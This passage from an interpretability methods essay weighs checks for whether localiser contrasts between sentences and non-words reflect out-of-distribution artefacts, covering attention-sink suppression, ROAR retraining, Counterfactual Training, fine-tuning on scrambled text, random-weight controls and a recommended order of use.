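Shi and colleagues' mask is one suitable tool, because it needs no training and does little harm. It stops the dimensions with the largest normalisation weights from entering attention. These weights are fixed, so the choice of dimensions doesn't depend on whether the input is a sentence or a list of non-words.

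The mask only weakens the sinks, so a contrast that shrinks by a third may have depended on them entirely. It also acts on the input to attention and leaves the large values in the residual stream, where a localiser would still detect them. Yona and colleagues zeroed the neurons that produce these values, which is more thorough. They also designed a targeted patch for the failure that repeated words cause and report that it doesn't reduce the model's overall performance.

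Their work gives another reason to try suppression on non-word lists. Sequences of similar but not identical tokens, which they call a cluster attack, also induced attention sinks. A list built from a few similar syllables might therefore disturb the sink even though no token repeats exactly.

For images, the equivalent is to add a register. The original registers require retraining the network, but Jiang and colleagues' method, which uses a blank token, does not. A researcher could apply it to both photographs and their scrambled versions, so that neither has high-norm patches.

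Suppression would be especially informative for contrasts that average over tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues averaged over tokens for arithmetic and theory of mind, but not for language. Hard sums contain more digits than easy ones. Suppose each digit is a token, so that an easy sum has 8 tokens, including the surrounding text, and a hard one has 11. Suppose also that a unit has a value of 500 at the first token and 1 at every other token.

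| Problem | Tokens | Average value of the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Easy sum | 8 | 63.4 |
| Hard sum | 11 | 46.4 |

The unit appears to respond 27% less to hard sums, and the drop is so consistent that the unit would rank near the bottom. If Jamaa and colleagues averaged in the same way, their bottom units may include massive activations, which could explain why removing those units did the most damage on MATH. Suppressing the massive values before running the localiser would test this, because such units should then no longer rank near the bottom.

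The main weakness of suppression is that later layers rely on the sink, so removing it completely can replace one OOD problem with another. The researcher therefore has to confirm that the altered network still handles ordinary text well. If the contrast remains after suppression, this rules out only massive activations as the cause, because strange input can also weaken the signal in later layers without them, as when the network falls back on a default answer.

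### Removing pixels and retraining

Training the network on the degraded stimuli addresses the problem more directly, because it brings them into the training distribution. The idea comes from research on feature importance, which estimates how much each pixel or word contributes to a network's decision. Researchers usually test such an estimate by removing the pixels it ranks highest and measuring how far accuracy falls. But a picture full of blank pixels is unlike anything in the training data, so accuracy may fall even if the removed pixels didn't matter.

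In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) proposed removing the pixels and retraining, a procedure they call ROAR. They replaced between 10% and 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour in both the training and test sets. They then trained five new networks from random weights on each modified version of the dataset and measured accuracy on the modified test images.

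One network classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when a random 90% of the pixels were removed, but networks trained on images degraded this way reached 63.53%. A lack of information in the remaining pixels therefore can't explain most of the 76-point fall.

Three common methods of ranking pixels seemed to work when the team removed the top-ranked pixels without retraining. After retraining, however, removing those pixels lowered accuracy no more than removing random ones, and often less. The team showed why with an artificial dataset of 16 features, only four of which carried information. They removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy soon fell without retraining, as if the useless features had been important, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 of them were gone.

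ROAR is less informative when accuracy doesn't fall. Hooker and colleagues point out that the removed pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may contain the same information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) used ROAR on small photographs and found that, for three ranking methods, accuracy didn't drop until 70% of the pixels were gone. The test also takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues created 540 modified datasets, and *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to only two of its methods because of the computation required. That paper adds that ROAR measures which inputs matter for accuracy overall, not which ones matter for a particular prediction.

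### The objection that it is a different network

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the one whose importance estimates they set out to test. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) go further in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that when a single trained network's confidence drops after words are replaced, the change in input is unambiguously the cause. Asking what would have happened if such inputs had been familiar means asking about a different network, trained on different data.

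They still think OOD inputs are a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what a network learned from its data. Suppose a network is trained to classify single words by sentiment, and a researcher measures a word's importance by replacing it with a blank marker that never appeared in training. The network's output for the marker can't come from the data. It depends largely on the initial random weights and the training settings, and so does every importance score that uses it.

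The objection counts against treating a retrained network as a substitute for the original. It doesn't make the distinction between F and O meaningless, because both are defined by how the same network would respond to other inputs. The argument about random weights also suggests repeating the contrast in several networks trained on the same data from different initial weights. If training doesn't determine the response to non-words, the contrast may vary widely among networks that handle sentences equally well. But a stable contrast would not rule out an artefact, because networks can share a tendency to give a default response to unfamiliar input.

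Hase and colleagues' solution, Counterfactual Training, trains the network on texts with missing words. They added a second version of every text to each training batch, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of the tokens. Across six text classification datasets, this lowered accuracy on intact texts by an average of 0.7 points but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with missing words.

They also compared several ways of removing the same words. In a standard network, replacing the words' vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than replacing the words with a blank marker. Since the same words were missing in each case, the gap must come from how abnormal the replacements were to the network. Counterfactual Training almost eliminated such differences.

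For each text, they also searched at random for the words whose removal most reduced the network's confidence in its answer. The table gives the average reduction in percentage points.

| Dataset | Standard training | Counterfactual Training |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 |

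This is close to the comparison a localiser study would need, because each column is a difference between intact and degraded inputs. In four of the five datasets, the difference is 37% to 43% smaller when the network has been trained on inputs with missing words, but in SNLI it barely changes. Not all of this reduction can be counted as OOD artefact, because training also teaches the network what to answer when words are missing, which changes how it uses the words that remain. The team also searched separately for each network, so the removed words may differ.

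### Making scrambled text familiar

To apply the idea to a localiser, a researcher fine-tunes a copy of the network on a mixture of intact and degraded texts, then repeats the contrast with new examples of both. Fine-tuning changes a network whatever the texts, so a second copy should receive the same amount of training on intact texts alone. Let D be the difference in response between intact and degraded stimuli. The share of the contrast that familiarity removes is

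(D(intact copy) − D(mixed copy)) / D(intact copy)

If D is 0.48 in the copy trained on intact texts and 0.20 in the other, the training has removed 0.28/0.48, or 58%, of D. If D is purely an OOD artefact, this share should be close to 100%, provided the training has made the stimuli fully familiar. If D reflects a functional contrast, the share should be close to zero, since training doesn't restore the structure missing from the stimuli.

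Familiarity needs checking, because some stimuli can't become fully predictable. A random list of non-words has no regular order, so the network can learn which fragments are common but not which comes next, and surprisal will stay fairly high however long the training lasts. Familiarity is better measured by whether new lists still produce activations far from those of the copy's other training texts.

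Fine-tuning can also give the network a new function. A network trained on scrambled sentences may learn to restore their order, and units that process sentence structure would then respond to scrambled text as well. The contrast between intact and scrambled text would shrink because of this new ability, but the calculation would count the change as an artefact. Testing whether the fine-tuned copy can answer questions that depend on the original word order would help to detect this.

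A stronger comparison uses language models trained from scratch on scrambled text only, like those in the earlier work on indifference to word order. These models have had little chance to learn sentence structure, and intact sentences are unusual input for them. A unit that responds more to text only because it is familiar should therefore respond more to scrambled text in such a model. If the stronger response to intact sentences in ordinary models reflects learned sentence structure, the difference should disappear in these models but not reverse.

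Separately trained models have no matching units, however, so the researcher can compare only the overall size and pattern of the contrast. The scrambling also has to be thorough, because if it moves whole words before the tokeniser splits them, the pieces of each word stay in order and the model can still learn something about order from them.

### The same contrast with random weights

One check replaces the trained weights with random ones, keeps the architecture and tokeniser, and repeats the contrast with several sets of random weights. A network with random weights has no training distribution, so any difference that remains must come from the stimuli or the architecture. A localiser selects the same percentage of units in any network, so the useful comparison is the size of the difference on new stimuli, not the number of units selected.

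AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *Brain-Like Language Processing via a Shallow Untrained Multihead Attention Network*, ran the sentences-against-non-words localiser on untrained networks. They kept the 4,096 units with the highest t-values and used them to predict brain responses to language. On average over five datasets, the units from LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.18 with trained weights and 0.24 with random ones. Those from GPT2-XL scored 0.21 with trained weights and 0.15 with random ones. A small untrained network that the team built from attention and normalisation scored 0.32.

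For 1,000 unconnected sentences, LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.34 with training and 0.13 without. For recordings of people listening to stories, it scored 0.01 with training and 0.24 without. What training adds is therefore visible in these scores for the unconnected sentences but not for the stories.

The response profile matters more for the localiser. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that the selected units of their small untrained network respond to the experimental conditions much as the brain's language regions do, and distinguish differences in words more reliably than differences in syntax. Because a network without training data produces this profile, a similar profile in trained models is weak evidence of either learned language processing or an OOD artefact.

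The most likely cause is the overlap in tokens between the texts. A random network still gives each token its own fixed vector, and attention mixes these vectors. Sentences share words such as "the" and "of", so a unit that happens to have large values for those words will also respond to new sentences. Word lists and Jabberwocky sentences keep only some of what sentences share, so they could produce an intermediate response.

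Two findings about brain prediction fit this account. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that averaging the token vectors, which ignores word order, did nearly as well as attention. *Neural Language Models are not Born Equal to Fit Brain Data* (2022) concludes that untrained models mostly capture the similarity of brain responses to words that occur in both the training and the test data.

The "untrained" network also still had one trained part, a tokeniser that had learned from text which strings are common. AlKhamissi and colleagues predicted brain activity better with such a tokeniser than with one that assigned a token to each word. Replacing the weights therefore leaves the tokeniser's training in place, along with any difference in token count that it causes.

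If the contrast disappears with random weights, it could still be an OOD artefact rather than a learned function, because both depend on training. High-norm patches, for example, appeared in DINOv2 only after the first third of training. The result also doesn't fully exclude incidental differences, since a trained network may amplify a difference in token count that has little effect in a random network.

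### Order of use

The checks on stimuli and recorded activations are a sensible place to start, because a difference that disappears after matching token counts needs no further explanation. Random weights come next, since they require only a few more passes over the same stimuli. If the contrast is about as strong with random weights as in the trained network, the researcher should improve the stimuli before going on. Ablating the top, bottom and matched units takes more compute, because each set requires a full round of benchmarks. Suppression is harder to set up, since the researcher has to find the units or neurons responsible and confirm that the network still works. Fine-tuning two copies takes still more compute, and training a large model from scratch is rarely feasible.

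The table assumes that the contrast has already survived the stimulus checks.

| Pattern of results | What a researcher can say |
|---|---|
| As strong with random weights | The stimuli or the architecture are enough to produce the contrast |
| Weak with random weights, gone after suppression | The contrast depends on massive activations or sinks |
| Survives suppression, fades when the stimuli become familiar | The contrast probably depends on strangeness, unless the copy learned to restore the missing structure |
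| Survives both, but ablation does no more damage than matched controls | The network distinguishes the conditions, but nothing shows that it relies on these units |
| Survives both, and ablation selectively damages the relevant ability | These units contribute to that ability in this network |

The last row is the strongest result, but it doesn't show that the units are sufficient for the ability. Hanna and colleagues point out that ablation identifies only necessary units and can miss others that matter as much.

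The results can also conflict. Suppose the contrast fades in the fine-tuned copy, but removing the selected units from the original network damages language and little else. The localiser may then have found language units because they react to unfamiliar text, for instance if such text weakens their responses more than those of other units. The ablation would still be good evidence about what the units do, but the size of their response to sentences and non-words would not measure how much language processing each input requires. If instead the contrast survives every check but ablation does no selective damage, the researcher can use the units to detect sentence structure but shouldn't call them a language network.
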